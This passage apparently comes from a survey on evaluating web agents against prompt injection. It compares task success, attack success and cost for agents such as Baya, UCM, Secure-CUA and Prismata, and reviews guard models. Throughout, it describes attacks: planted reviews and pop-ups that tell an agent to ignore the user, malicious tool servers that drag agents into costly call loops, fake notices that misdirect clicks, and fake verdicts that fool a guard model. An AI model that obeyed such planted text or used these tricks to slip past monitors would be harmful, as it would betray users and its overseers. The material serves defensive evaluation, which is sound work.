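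API access doesn't always save money. When Chow and colleagues gave their reactive agent API access as well as a browser, its token use roughly quadrupled and its cost doubled. The difference from Steiner and colleagues' results may be due to the tools. Steiner and colleagues' agents had a few functions made for shopping, while Chow and colleagues' agent had long lists of general functions and could switch between them and the browser.

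### Cost under attack

Suppose the fake kettle review sends the agent to the account page, where it spends eight steps looking for the address form before giving up and returning to finish its summary. The user's task succeeds and the attack fails, which is the best of the four outcomes. But the user still pays for eight useless steps, and perhaps for the agent to reread them at every later step. A tester who measures cost only on pages without attacks will miss this extra cost.

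Reading the planted text costs little, far less than extra steps do. The attacks in *WebTrap* added an average of 686 tokens in the browser tests. At the hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, the agent's reading them once costs about $0.002, and reading them at each of 20 steps costs about $0.04.

Attacks can also raise the cost per completed task without lengthening runs, because more runs fail. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small web agent on 150 form-filling tasks, with a model simulating the pages. Before any special training, the agent completed 74.89% of the tasks on clean pages and an average of 48.07% under three trained attackers. If clean and attacked runs cost the same, each completed task would cost about 56% more under attack. Some failures may not have been the agent's fault, because the simulating model could remove a button the task needed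 when it added the attacker's notice.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents that call tools, reports token use and model calls separately for attacked and clean runs. An undefended agent averaged 13,797 tokens in attacked runs and 4,654 in clean ones, though it made almost the same number of model calls. The attack didn't necessarily cause the whole increase, because the attacked runs were all email, calendar and file tasks, while the clean ones also covered banking, travel and Slack.

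Some attacks are designed to raise the cost of a run. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious tool server that draws an agent into a long chain of unnecessary calls before giving it the correct result. This raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times. The attack was designed to let the task succeed, so checking only the user's task would not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues studied tools that return padded results, which add to the bill when the agent rereads them. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal one.

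Both teams gave the attacker control of a tool, which is more power than a reviewer has on someone else's shop. The shop can limit the length of a review, and an agent may never return to that review. These multiples are therefore a warning about untrusted tools and sites, not an estimate of what a fake review could do. A reviewer could still try to trap an agent in a loop, as in StakeBench's attacks on platforms.

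A simple protection is to limit the time or number of actions for each task. Shapira and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit to the request, so that an agent asked for a summary can't take fifty steps. This caps the cost, but the user may still not get her summary, and almost any limit would leave room for a single harmful action.

Attacked runs can also cost less than clean ones, for example when a guard model stops the task at the first sign of an attack and leaves the work undone. The tester should therefore compare each attacked run with a clean run of the same task, and report the cost separately for each of the four outcomes.

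The cost of a defence should also be measured on tasks without attacks. *AttriGuard* measured token use on attacked tasks, and its defence roughly doubled the main agent's input tokens with a Llama model but added little with Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because the undefended Gemini agent had spent extra tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions. Comparing against that baseline understates how many tokens a defence will add on clean pages, which are most of the pages it will run on.

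The most useful single figure for attacked runs is probably their total cost divided by the number of runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed. If agents P, Q and R from the earlier example each cost $0.30 per attacked run, P would cost $0.46 per safely completed task, R $0.60 and Q $3.00. This figure counts a successful attack, such as a stolen parcel, the same as a harmless failure, such as an unfinished summary, so the tester should always publish the attack success rate beside it.

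## Comparing agents on all three measures: a worked example

Few evaluations measure task success, attack success and cost together, but Chow and colleagues did so for four agents in their evaluation of Baya. Baya is well ahead in their headline figures, but some of the comparisons change when we examine how they produced those figures.

### The four agents

Baya writes a program for each request before it reads anything on the live site, then runs the program. The planning model works from a description of the site's functions that Baya's developers prepared in advance. The description gives each function's inputs and outputs, what the program must do before calling it, what it changes on the site, and which errors it can return.

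GitLab has over a thousand functions, too many for the model to read for every task, so Baya gives the model a short catalogue and lets it look up details as needed. The model works in a sandbox without network access or passwords. It writes a Python program and a set of tests that imitate the site's responses, including failures such as an empty search result. A separate process then runs the program on the live site, and the model can revise the program if it fails.

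As in the earlier kettle example, planted text can change which product the program picks but can't add a step. Piet and colleagues proposed this design in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026). They stress that a trusted interface can still return untrustworthy content.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two reactive agents. The browser-only agent clicks and types on pages. The hybrid agent can also call site functions, and it received the same function descriptions and site notes as Baya. The fourth agent, UCM, by Nikolić and colleagues, masks anything strangers wrote on a page.

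### The headline figures

The task success rates come from 581 WebArena tasks, which Chow and colleagues regraded so that agents could pass without using a browser. The attack success rates come from WASP's 84 cases. The last column is the cost per task divided by the task success rate.

| Agent | Task success | Attack success | Cost per task | Time per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
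| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds | $0.90 |
| Hybrid | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds | $0.52 |
| Browser-only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds | $0.29 |
| UCM (GitLab only) | 75.3% | 0% | $4.01 | 469 seconds | $5.32 |

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division to estimate what a correct answer costs if the user keeps retrying until she gets one. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for web agents, because an agent that lacks a necessary function will fail every time, and a failed attempt may leave a half-finished order. Each retry also gives an attacker another chance. The column therefore doesn't show what it would cost to retry a task until it succeeds.

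Baya costs twice as much as the hybrid agent per attempt but only 1.7 times as much per completed task. Over 100 tasks, it would complete 11 more and cost about $35 more, or $3.18 for each extra completed task.

Baya completed more tasks than UCM at a lower cost, and no attack succeeded against either, so UCM is off the Pareto frontier. The other three agents are on it. From the browser-only agent to the hybrid agent to Baya, each step brings more completed tasks and fewer successful attacks, but also costs more and takes longer. Kapoor and colleagues drew frontiers for accuracy and cost, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on them. Adding a third measure gives each agent another way to stay on the frontier.

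If time also counts, an earlier version of Baya could be worth considering again. It wrote a structured list of function calls instead of a Python program, and completed 59.0% of the tasks, averaged over the three models, at $0.73 and 82 seconds per task. The current version completes more tasks for slightly less money but takes four times as long. Since the earlier version also fixed its steps in advance, it may be the only fast agent here that is protected against hijacking, but Chow and colleagues didn't report any attack tests on it.

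### What the attack success rates measure

The headline attack success rates are intermediate, so they include diverted runs that never reached the attacker's goal. Each is a simple average over six settings (three models on two sites). The table below gives the intermediate attack success rate in each setting, followed by the share of user tasks completed under attack. The average task completion rates are calculated from the other rows.

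| Model and site | Baya | Hybrid | Browser-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GitLab | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, forum | 0% / 61.1% | 0% / 91.7% | 25.0% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GitLab | 0% / 100% | 6.2% / 100% | 4.2% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, forum | 0% / 77.8% | 52.8% / 27.8% | 27.8% / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, GitLab | 0% / 50.0% | 2.1% / 77.7% | 46.0% / 92.0% |
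| DeepSeek V4 Flash, forum | 0% / 61.1% | 36.1% / 50.0% | 50.0% / 36.0% |
| **Average** | **0% / 75.0%** | **16.2% / 74.5%** | **25.5% / 79.7%** |

End-to-end attack success was zero in every setting except one. The hybrid agent with DeepSeek reached the attacker's goal in two of its 36 forum runs (5.6%), which brings the hybrid agent's average over the six settings to 0.9%. The browser-only agent, which had the worst headline rate, averaged zero, the same as Baya.

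The averages also don't show how much the result depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hybrid agent withstood all 84 attacks without any dedicated defence, so these tests don't show that Baya is safer than the hybrid agent for someone who plans to use that model.

Some of the percentages also don't match the number of cases. GitLab had 48 attack cases, and no whole number out of 48 gives 46.0%, 77.7% or 92.0%. The cause may be harmless, such as a few missing runs, but publishing the counts would let readers check.

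Baya's advantage in task success mostly disappears under attack. The browser-only agent was far behind Baya on WebArena, but it completed 79.7% of the user tasks in WASP, compared with Baya's 75.0%. Evtimov and colleagues chose easy user tasks for WASP, which may have suited an agent that just clicks the right button. Baya's worst result, 50.0% with DeepSeek on GitLab, would result if it always completed one of the site's two user tasks and never the other. The attacks probably didn't cause these failures, since the planted text can't reach Baya's planning model, but confirming this would require running the same tasks without attacks.

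Baya finished the user's task without being diverted in 75.0% of attacked runs. For the reactive agents, we can calculate only the limits of this rate, because Chow and colleagues don't report how often diversion and task success coincided. Working through each setting, we get 62.5% to 73.5% for the hybrid agent and 56.5% to 68.5% for the browser-only agent. Baya comes first, but its lead over the hybrid agent could be as small as 1.5 percentage points. If only completed attacks count against an agent, the browser-only agent comes first with 79.7%.

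### Comparing the same models and sites

Chow and colleagues tested task success with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. For the security tests, they replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also measured task success on four sites but ran attacks on only two. Each agent's task success and security figures therefore come from partly different sets of models and sites.

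Two models and two sites appear in both tests. Averaging just those four settings, with equal weight on each, gives:

| Agent | Task success: headline | Task success: matched | Intermediate attack success: headline | Intermediate attack success: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 87.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 66.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 14.8% |
| Browser-only | 55.1% | 49.1% | 25.5% | 14.2% |

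In the matched settings, Baya still combines high task success with no successful attacks, but the hybrid agent no longer looks safer than the browser-only agent. Its advantage in the headline table came from the DeepSeek runs, especially on GitLab, where attacks diverted the browser-only agent in 46.0% of runs and the hybrid agent in 2.1%. The headline table alone could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that giving an agent access to site functions makes it safer.

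The matched figures are useful only for checking whether the same systems did well on both measures. They are not a better estimate of general task success, because half their weight comes from the forum, where Baya's lead was unusually large, and they leave out both shop sites, where the hybrid agent sometimes beat Baya.

The model also affects whether Baya is worth its price. Its lead over the hybrid agent was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.8 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. If Baya's extra cost were the same with every model, each additional completed task would cost about $1.50 with Sonnet and about $15 with Luna. The real figures could be quite different, because Chow and colleagues give only one average cost for each agent.

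### UCM on GitLab alone

UCM's row in the headline table compares its results on one site and one model with averages over several. Chow and colleagues ran it only on GitLab, the one site in their test for which its developers had published masking rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model for every agent, the GitLab results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed, of 154 | Attack success, intermediate and end-to-end | User tasks completed under attack |
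|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 143 (92.9%) | 0% | 100% |
| Hybrid | 119 (77.3%) | 0% | 100% |
| UCM | 116 (75.3%) | 0% | 100% |
| Browser-only | 100 (64.9%) | 0% | 100% |

UCM trails Baya by 2.5 percentage points in the headline table, but by 17.6 points when both are scored on the same tasks. The 17.6-point gap is too large to be chance. Baya failed only 11 tasks, so UCM completed at most 11 that Baya didn't, while Baya completed at least 27 that UCM didn't.

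UCM's lead over the browser-only agent is harder to interpret because UCM was allowed up to 120 steps per task and the browser-only agent 30. UCM may also have completed fewer tasks than it could have. Its planning model normally can't receive free text from masked content, such as the name of a project's top contributor, unless a user approves the text first. Nikolić and colleagues found that four of their 41 GitLab task templates needed this approval option. Chow and colleagues don't say whether they turned it on. If they left it off and about a tenth of the 154 tasks needed it, UCM could have completed about 15 more with it on, but would still be behind Baya.

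The security columns show no difference between the four agents, because all of them withstood every attack. Running Nikolić and colleagues' strengthened WASP attacks on all four would have been more informative.

The cost comparison has a similar problem to the task success comparison. UCM's $4.01 can only come from GitLab, whereas Baya's $0.70 may include other sites and models. It is also a mean, which a few very long runs can raise considerably. In Nikolić and colleagues' own tests on GitLab, the most expensive runs were failures that used up all 120 steps. Baya is probably cheaper to run, but medians for both agents on the same GitLab tasks would show the difference much better.

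UCM, however, is easier to prepare. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 masking rules for each site they labelled, while Baya needs a complete set of documented functions. Listing fixed and variable costs separately, as *AI Agents That Matter* did, would help here. At the reported averages, Baya costs $3.31 less per task than UCM. If Baya's interface cost a hypothetical $3,000 more to prepare, the savings would cover that after about 900 tasks.

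### What zero successful attacks can prove

An attack success rate of zero in 84 cases doesn't rule out a higher true rate. The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. This formula can't show the remaining uncertainty here, because it gives a margin of zero whenever p is zero, even after only three cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using it for small tests and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width when p is zero.

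There is also a simple exact method. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

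| Independent attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For quick estimates, 3 ÷ n is close enough once n is above about 30.

The limit of 3.5% for Baya assumes that WASP's 84 cases are independent, but they form 21 groups of four, and the cases in each group share an attacker goal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that when the results within such a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. If this is true of WASP's groups, Baya withstood 21 independent attacks and the limit is 13.3%. We can't estimate how closely results within a group agree from Baya's results, because every attack failed.

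Even 21 may overstate the number of independent tests. Evtimov and colleagues used the same two wordings for every goal, one for text in the page and one for text in a link. If an agent's resistance depends mainly on the wording rather than the attacker's goal, the 84 cases are closer to two independent tests. The limit for two tests is 78%, so we could conclude almost nothing from the result.

Chow and colleagues ran the cases with three models, which gave 252 runs per agent. Treating these runs as independent would lower the limit to 1.2%, but the extra runs contain no new attacks. A tester who wants a lower limit should write more attacks that differ in their goals, wording and position on the page.

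These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones tested from WASP, not to attacks written for a particular agent by someone who has studied it. Baya's design is a better reason to expect low rates of hijacking than the 84 failed attacks are. The hybrid agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same statistical limit as Baya with the same model, but it doesn't have that kind of design.

### Three ways to choose an agent

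A buyer can set a maximum attack success rate and choose the cheapest agent that meets it. If the limit is an intermediate rate of 5%, only Baya and UCM qualify, and Baya is cheaper. If the limit is an end-to-end rate of 1%, all four agents qualify, and the browser-only agent is the cheapest at $0.16 per task. If the buyer wants to be 95% confident that the true end-to-end rate is below 1%, none of them qualifies, because 84 attacks are too few to show it.

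This method is easy to apply and suits an organisation that has to meet a fixed standard. It also needs a floor on task success, or the imagined agent that refuses everything will win. The buyer should set both floors before she sees the results, since small changes to the floors can change which agent wins.

Another approach is to publish the frontier and let readers choose from it. This works well for a public comparison, where the evaluator doesn't know what each reader needs. The frontier identifies agents that nobody should buy at the measured prices, but it doesn't show whether a particular buyer should prefer Baya or the browser-only agent. It also counts every difference, however small. On GitLab, the hybrid agent completed three more tasks than UCM, which puts UCM behind it on task success, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

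The third approach, expected loss, puts a price on everything that can go wrong. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add the cost of running a model to the cost of its errors and the cost of waiting for it. For a web agent, we can add the cost of successful attacks:

Expected loss per task = C + F × (1 − S) + W × T + q × A × H

C is the cost of running the agent, F is the cost to the user of a failed task, and S is the task success rate. W is the cost of each second of waiting, T is the time in seconds, and q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection. A is the attack success rate, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. The buyer chooses the agent with the lowest total.

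### How much harm would justify Baya's price?

The buyer may not know H, but she can work out how large it would have to be to change her decision. Suppose she is choosing between Baya and the hybrid agent, and 1% of her tasks meet an injection. To begin with, she ignores the differences in task success and waiting time. Baya costs $0.3525 more per task, so the break-even harm is:

- Using intermediate attack success: $0.3525 ÷ (0.01 × 0.162) = about $218
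- Using end-to-end attack success: $0.3525 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0093) = about $3,800

The two answers are consistent because they average the harm over different events. The $218 is the average harm from a run in which the attack diverts the agent, including the many runs that only waste a few steps. The $3,800 is the average harm from an attack that reaches its goal. In this test, the attack reached its goal in roughly one diverted run in 17, and $3,800 is about 17 times $218. Multiplying the intermediate rate by the cost of a stolen account is a common mistake that would greatly exaggerate the expected harm.

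The end-to-end break-even figure is very uncertain because it depends on two successful attacks in 252 runs. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the Wilson interval for the true attack success rate is about 0.2% to 2.8%, so the break-even harm could be anywhere from about $1,200 to $16,000. There is no end-to-end break-even figure for the comparison with the browser-only agent, because no attack on that agent reached its goal.

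The 1% is an assumption too. Zellinger and Thomson suggest recalculating the result over a range of values when a price is uncertain, and the same can be done for the share of tasks that meet an injection:

| Tasks that meet an injection | Break-even harm per diverted run | Break-even harm per completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $380 |
| 1% | $218 | $3,800 |
| 0.1% | $2,180 | $38,000 |
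| 0.01% | $21,800 | $380,000 |

Khodayari and Acharya found injections on roughly one web page in 100,000. An agent that opened ten random pages per task would be on the bottom row, where few users would pay for Baya on security grounds. But an agent that reads product reviews or public bug reports every day visits the pages where attackers would plant text, so it could be on a much higher row.

Baya looks better when task success is counted again, because its failure rate is 11.1 percentage points lower than the hybrid agent's. If each failure costs the user more than $3.18, Baya is worth its extra running cost even with no attackers.

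Baya looks worse when waiting time is included again. Zellinger and Thomson price waiting at $1 a minute, or $60 an hour, in one of their examples. At that rate, Baya's extra four minutes cost $4.01 per task, more than ten times its extra running cost. The break-even harm per diverted run rises from $218 to about $2,700. Without attacks, a failed task would have to cost about $39 for Baya to pay for itself. Users who leave the agent to work overnight can ignore the waiting cost.

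Zellinger and Thomson conclude that mistakes usually cost far more than running a model, so people automating important work should generally use the most capable model available. Their experiments used difficult maths questions and involved no attackers. The same reasoning makes a stronger case for using Baya to manage a company's code, where a failed or hijacked task could be expensive, than to buy a kettle.

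### The case against a single score

It is tempting to combine the three measures into one number and rank the agents by it. Suppose an evaluator takes the task success rate, subtracts the intermediate attack success rate, and then subtracts some number of points for each dollar of running cost:

| Agent | Score at 10 points per dollar | Score at 100 points per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Baya | 70.8 | 8.1 |
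| Hybrid | 47.1 | 16.0 |
| Browser-only | 28.0 | 13.9 |
| UCM | 35.2 | −325.3 |

The two columns differ only in how much the evaluator values a completed task. Baya wins easily at $10 and comes third at $1. Both values are reasonable for some users, but a reader who sees only the final ranking won't know which one the evaluator chose.

The score also counts a hijacked run as exactly as bad as an unfinished task, so an agent that empties more bank accounts can make up for it by summarising more reviews. Few people would accept this weighting if they saw it written out. Subtracting the full attack success rate also implies that every task meets an attack.

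Weighted scores can also fail to rank a sensible choice first, whatever the weights. For example, three equally secure agents might complete 60% of tasks at $0.10 per task, 68% at $0.30 and 80% at $0.50. All three are on the frontier, and a buyer who can spend at most $0.30 per task should choose the middle one. But no dollar value assigned to a completed task ranks it first, because any value high enough to put it ahead of the cheapest agent puts the most expensive agent ahead of both.

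Expected loss is also a weighted score, so some of these objections apply to it. But its weights are amounts of money, which a buyer can estimate for her own work and change if she disagrees. She can only do this if the evaluator publishes the separate measures. An evaluator who also publishes a ranking should state the prices it uses and show how much they can change before the order of the agents changes.

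### What a report should state

- **The systems tested:** the model, harness, defences and step limit for each agent, and any model or site that appears in only some of the tests.
- **The attacks:** what the attacker controls, how many separate templates there are, and whether anyone adapted them to each agent.
- **Attack results:** intermediate and end-to-end successes as counts, for each model and site, with an upper limit wherever the count is zero.
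- **Task results:** success on the same tasks with and without attacks, and how often the task and the attack both succeeded.
- **Costs:** the mean and median per task, the cost per completed task, the time taken and the preparation each site needed, along with the date of the prices.
- **Any overall ranking:** the floors or prices that produced it, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results.

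## What tests of other defences show about the trade-offs

Baya avoids planted text by using functions that somebody has to build for each site. Other defences let the agent use an ordinary browser but hide strangers' text from it, limit what it can click, or have another model check every page for attacks. Their developers rarely measured security, task success and cost in the same runs, so readers often have to infer the trade-offs from separate results.

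### Masking strangers' text

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), by Nikolić and colleagues, replaces strangers' text with labelled blanks. A second model answers the agent's questions about the hidden text, but only in restricted forms, such as a date or a yes or no. The agent can ask at most five questions about each blank and offer at most ten choices per question, which makes it hard to reconstruct the text letter by letter.

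To measure task success and cost, the team built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, with ten tasks each. Half the tasks needed only the site's own content, such as filtering products by size, while the rest needed something a stranger had written, such as an email that the agent had to answer. Three models attempted every task three times with masks and three times without. Task success stayed about the same. Masks raised the median cost by 5% to 84%, with larger increases when tasks depended on hidden text.

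About 15% of tasks became cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues think this happened because the masks removed clutter, so the agent used a site's filter instead of scrolling through a long list. This explanation is plausible, but the team designed these sites and labelled every element correctly, which makes them an easy setting for the defence.

On WebArena's GitLab, UCM completed most of the tasks that the undefended agent could do, and all of them when a user could approve masked free text. The cost figures cover only the models, not the user's time.

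The attack test was small. WASP's original user task asks the agent to comment on an issue, which it can do without reading the issue. Nikolić and colleagues made the choice of comment depend on the issue's text, gave the issues less suspicious titles, and had a model rewrite failed attacks for up to five rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 attacker goals, they got these results:

| Defence | Attack success | Task success without attacks | Task success under attack |
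|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% | 97% |
| A warning in the prompt | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| UCM | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If we count the 12 goals as 12 independent attacks, UCM's true attack success rate could be as high as 22%. UCM's design is much stronger evidence than this test that planted text can't add new steps. We also can't conclude much from the perfect task scores, because every run used the same easy task. And the design only works if the labels are right. With one element mislabelled, UCM resisted attacks only about as well as the simple warning did.

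### Two prices for the same defence

Chow and colleagues measured a cost of $4.01 per task for UCM, about 25 times the $0.16 for their browser-only agent. UCM's developers found an increase of at most 84%, and both results can be right.

The two ratios have different baselines. Nikolić and colleagues tested the agent with and without masks in one harness, where it works from screenshots. Chow and colleagues compared that harness with a different one that had a lower step limit, and their $0.16 figure covers several sites and models. Much of the 25-fold gap may therefore be due to differences other than masking.

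The range of 1.05 to 1.84 compares medians from the ten custom sites, while $4.01 is a mean from GitLab, where UCM failed 38 of its 154 tasks. Long failures could have raised that mean well above the median. For example, if each of the 116 completed tasks cost $1 and each failure cost $13.20, the median would be $1 and the mean $4.01. These costs are invented, but long failures were the most expensive runs in the developers' own GitLab tests.

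The developers also priced their runs with caching. Without it, an agent that resends a long history at every step could cost several times as much to run. To settle the question, a tester would have to run the same GitLab tasks with the masks on and off, using the same step limit and caching policy, and publish both the mean and the median.

### Fixing one action at a time

UCM controls what information the hidden text can pass to the agent, but not what the agent does with the answer. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) object that a false "yes" goes back to the main model, which can then choose any action. Their system makes the model commit to what it will do before it gets the answer.

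At each step, Secure-CUA masks the page and has a model write a short program for the next action only. The program specifies what to ask about the hidden text and what to do with each possible answer. A separate model reads the text and answers, and the program produces one action. Another model finds the right button or field on the masked page, and ordinary software clicks or types.

This design can also handle free text without a user's approval. If a shopkeeper wants to copy a customer's review into a product description, the program specifies the description field and passes the review as a sealed value, so the review affects what the agent types but not where it types.

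The team compared Secure-CUA with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier defence that writes one program for the whole task before looking at any page. Each agent attempted 400 WebArena tasks five times with each of three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol), for a total of 6,000 runs per agent. The undefended agent's tokens and time below are averages of the published results for each site and model. The last column is tokens divided by task success.

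| Agent | Task success | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% | 375,000 | 141 seconds | 680,000 |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds | 773,000 |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds | 1,380,000 |

On average, Secure-CUA lost very little task success and used 10% more tokens, but took three times as long. CaMeL-CUA used the fewest tokens per attempt, but failed so often that it used the most per completed task. Choudhary and colleagues give no dollar costs, and Secure-CUA splits its tokens between models with different prices, so readers can't calculate its cost from the token totals.

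The average loss is small, but results varied widely between models and sites. With Gemini, Secure-CUA beat the undefended agent by 20.4 percentage points on the shop administration site. With Opus, it lost up to 13.4 points on a single site. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work helps by giving the main model less to keep track of. However, Secure-CUA also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to locate buttons, while the undefended agent had to locate them with its own model. Some of the gain with Gemini may come from Sonnet locating buttons more accurately. Giving the undefended agent the same help would show how much.

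CaMeL-CUA's score also calls for caution, because the system always used GPT-5, an older model, to write its plans and could not revise them. But the design probably accounts for much of a gap as large as 40 points, since it is hard to plan every click before seeing the pages. Baya also plans in advance and does much better, but it calls documented functions, so it doesn't have to predict what a page will look like.

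### A proof in place of an attack test

Choudhary and colleagues used clean pages, with no attacks, in all 6,000 runs, so Secure-CUA's attack success rate is unknown. The argument for its security is a proof that assumes the rules label all hostile text as untrusted, the model finds the right button on the masked page, and the software has no relevant bugs. The proof doesn't rule out hostile text producing wrong answers, provided the program uses them only as planned, so outcome manipulation remains possible.

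In an attack on CaMeL-CUA, the user's task was to upvote a particular forum post, and a fake moderator's notice on the page gave false positions for the voting buttons. The agent downvoted a different post in four out of five runs. Its program didn't change and still specified the upvote button, but the model that located the button used the false positions from the notice. A fixed plan therefore isn't enough to stop an attack if a model that reads hostile text decides where each click lands.

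We can't estimate how often such attacks work from five runs of one attack on one task. Secure-CUA's masks should hide the notice, and running the same attack on it would have been a natural way to check.

The team also argues that UCM's restricted answers are too limited for common tasks, because 47.6% of Secure-CUA's own questions asked for free text. This overstates the problem, because Secure-CUA's model can often choose between free text and a restricted answer. For example, to find a post by a certain user, it can ask for the author's name and compare it with the target name, while UCM would ask whether the name matches and get a yes or no. UCM's developers found that only four of their 41 kinds of GitLab task needed free text.

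### Limiting what a task can reach

UCM and Secure-CUA relied on hand-written labels in their main tests. *Prismata* has language models work out the labels while the agent browses. It also removes controls that the task doesn't need. An agent summarising kettle reviews, for example, doesn't need the account page.

Prismata uses a model that sees only the user's request to decide whose content the task needs: the site's own, customers', sellers' or advertisers'. A model then judges whether the task needs each button and link, based only on the request, the control itself and the page elements that enclose it. Prismata also works down the page, labelling each element according to who wrote it before looking inside, so a heading such as "Reviews" can mark everything below it as customers' text before a model reads any of it. Ordinary code deletes what the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted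 content read-only, and blocks actions outside these limits.

An agent asked to summarise reviews still sees the planted review, which may distort the summary. Choudhary and colleagues add that the planted text could steer the agent to any control the task allows. Prismata's developers exclude such attacks from their claims.

A check of the method's assumptions about page layout covered 5,664 pages with 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of the pieces enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and in all but 94 cases a clue such as a heading came first. This is good evidence that the method suits ordinary pages. But the 94 exceptions, about 0.1%, don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed, because an attacker who knows the design will look for such places.

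The main attack test used three kinds of pop-up on WebArena. One offered a shortcut, another falsely announced that the task was complete, and the last contained an instruction to ignore the user's request. A click on the pop-up counted as a successful attack. *Prismata* reports these results with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, with cost and time from a smaller set of 20 tasks:

| | Undefended | With Prismata |
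|---|---|---|
| Task success without attacks | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Task success under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Attack success | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Cost of 20 tasks | $1.11 | $1.62 |
| Total time of model requests | 1,650 seconds | 4,128 seconds |

Prismata reduced task success on clean pages by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Under pop-up attacks, it raised task success by 18.5 points. The gain outweighs the loss only if more than about 15% of tasks involve such an attack. Few users will face attacks that often, so most would give up some completed tasks in return for security.

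Over-cautious labels may explain part of the loss. An expert labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour per page. On those pages, GPT-5.4-nano, one of the six models tested, kept only 83% of the elements that the expert would have kept. It rarely made the more dangerous mistake of keeping elements that the expert would have removed, as 99% of what it kept was also acceptable to the expert.

The cost rose by 47%, and the model requests took two and a half times as long in total. Many requests run at once, so the user's wait may grow by less. Reusing text and earlier labels saved $2.92 over the 20 tasks, but it would save less on a first visit to an unfamiliar site.

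Prismata's other attack tests were limited. On WASP, one of 42 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against Prismata, hardly a difference. Attacks adapted to the defence were more informative. On the 20 tasks, their success rate fell from between 65% and 100%, depending on the pop-up, to zero. With so few tasks for each kind of pop-up, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

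### Guard models

A guard model reads the same pages as the agent and looks for attacks. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two guards, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion. While the agent chooses its next action, the guard examines the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text. The action goes ahead unless the guard detects an injection, in which case the harness holds the action and asks the user whether to proceed. If the user refuses, the task ends.

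The larger guard detected 98.4% of the attacks in the team's own test set, but only 90.2% of pop-up attacks and 87.6% of those in VPI-Bench, an earlier collection by some of the same researchers. It did better in tests with actual agents, though both agents used models that are now old. Without the guard, attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 84% to 97% of runs, depending on the site, and with it none did. For an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the guard cut the success rate from 17–37% to at most 1.7%.

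The guards took 2.15 and 3.24 seconds per step, and the agents took at least 5.43. Each guard runs at the same time as the agent, so it adds no delay unless the agent is faster. An agent that needed only two seconds would wait more than a second for the larger guard. Chen and colleagues don't report the cost of running the guard, which needs its own graphics processor.

Several of the same researchers then built a successor, *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and trained it on about 177,000 examples. They trained it further on attacks aimed at the guard itself, and then against a model that kept rewriting its attacks to get past WARD. WARD's two versions are much smaller than the earlier guards and detected every attack in four collections not used in their training. When WARD ran beside two kinds of agent, no VPI-Bench attack succeeded. It was also faster than every agent tested.

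The two papers report different results on how easily an attacker can fool the older guard. Chen and colleagues added an instruction telling the guard to declare the page safe, and its detection rate on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, apparently because the instruction looked suspicious. Cao and colleagues planted a fake verdict in the guard's own output format, and the larger version's detection rate fell to 51.3%. The first result shows only that the guard resisted one clumsy attempt. WARD withstood the fake verdicts, but an attacker with ten tries per case got past it in 3% to 6% of cases.

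Neither paper reports how many of the users' tasks succeeded under attack. This matters because the defence includes ending the task, so a guard that stops every attacked task, like the one in the DoomArena tests, leaves the user's work unfinished. A guard could avoid this by removing the planted text and letting the agent continue, but it would then have to locate the text precisely as well as detecting that the page contains some.

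### How false alarms add up

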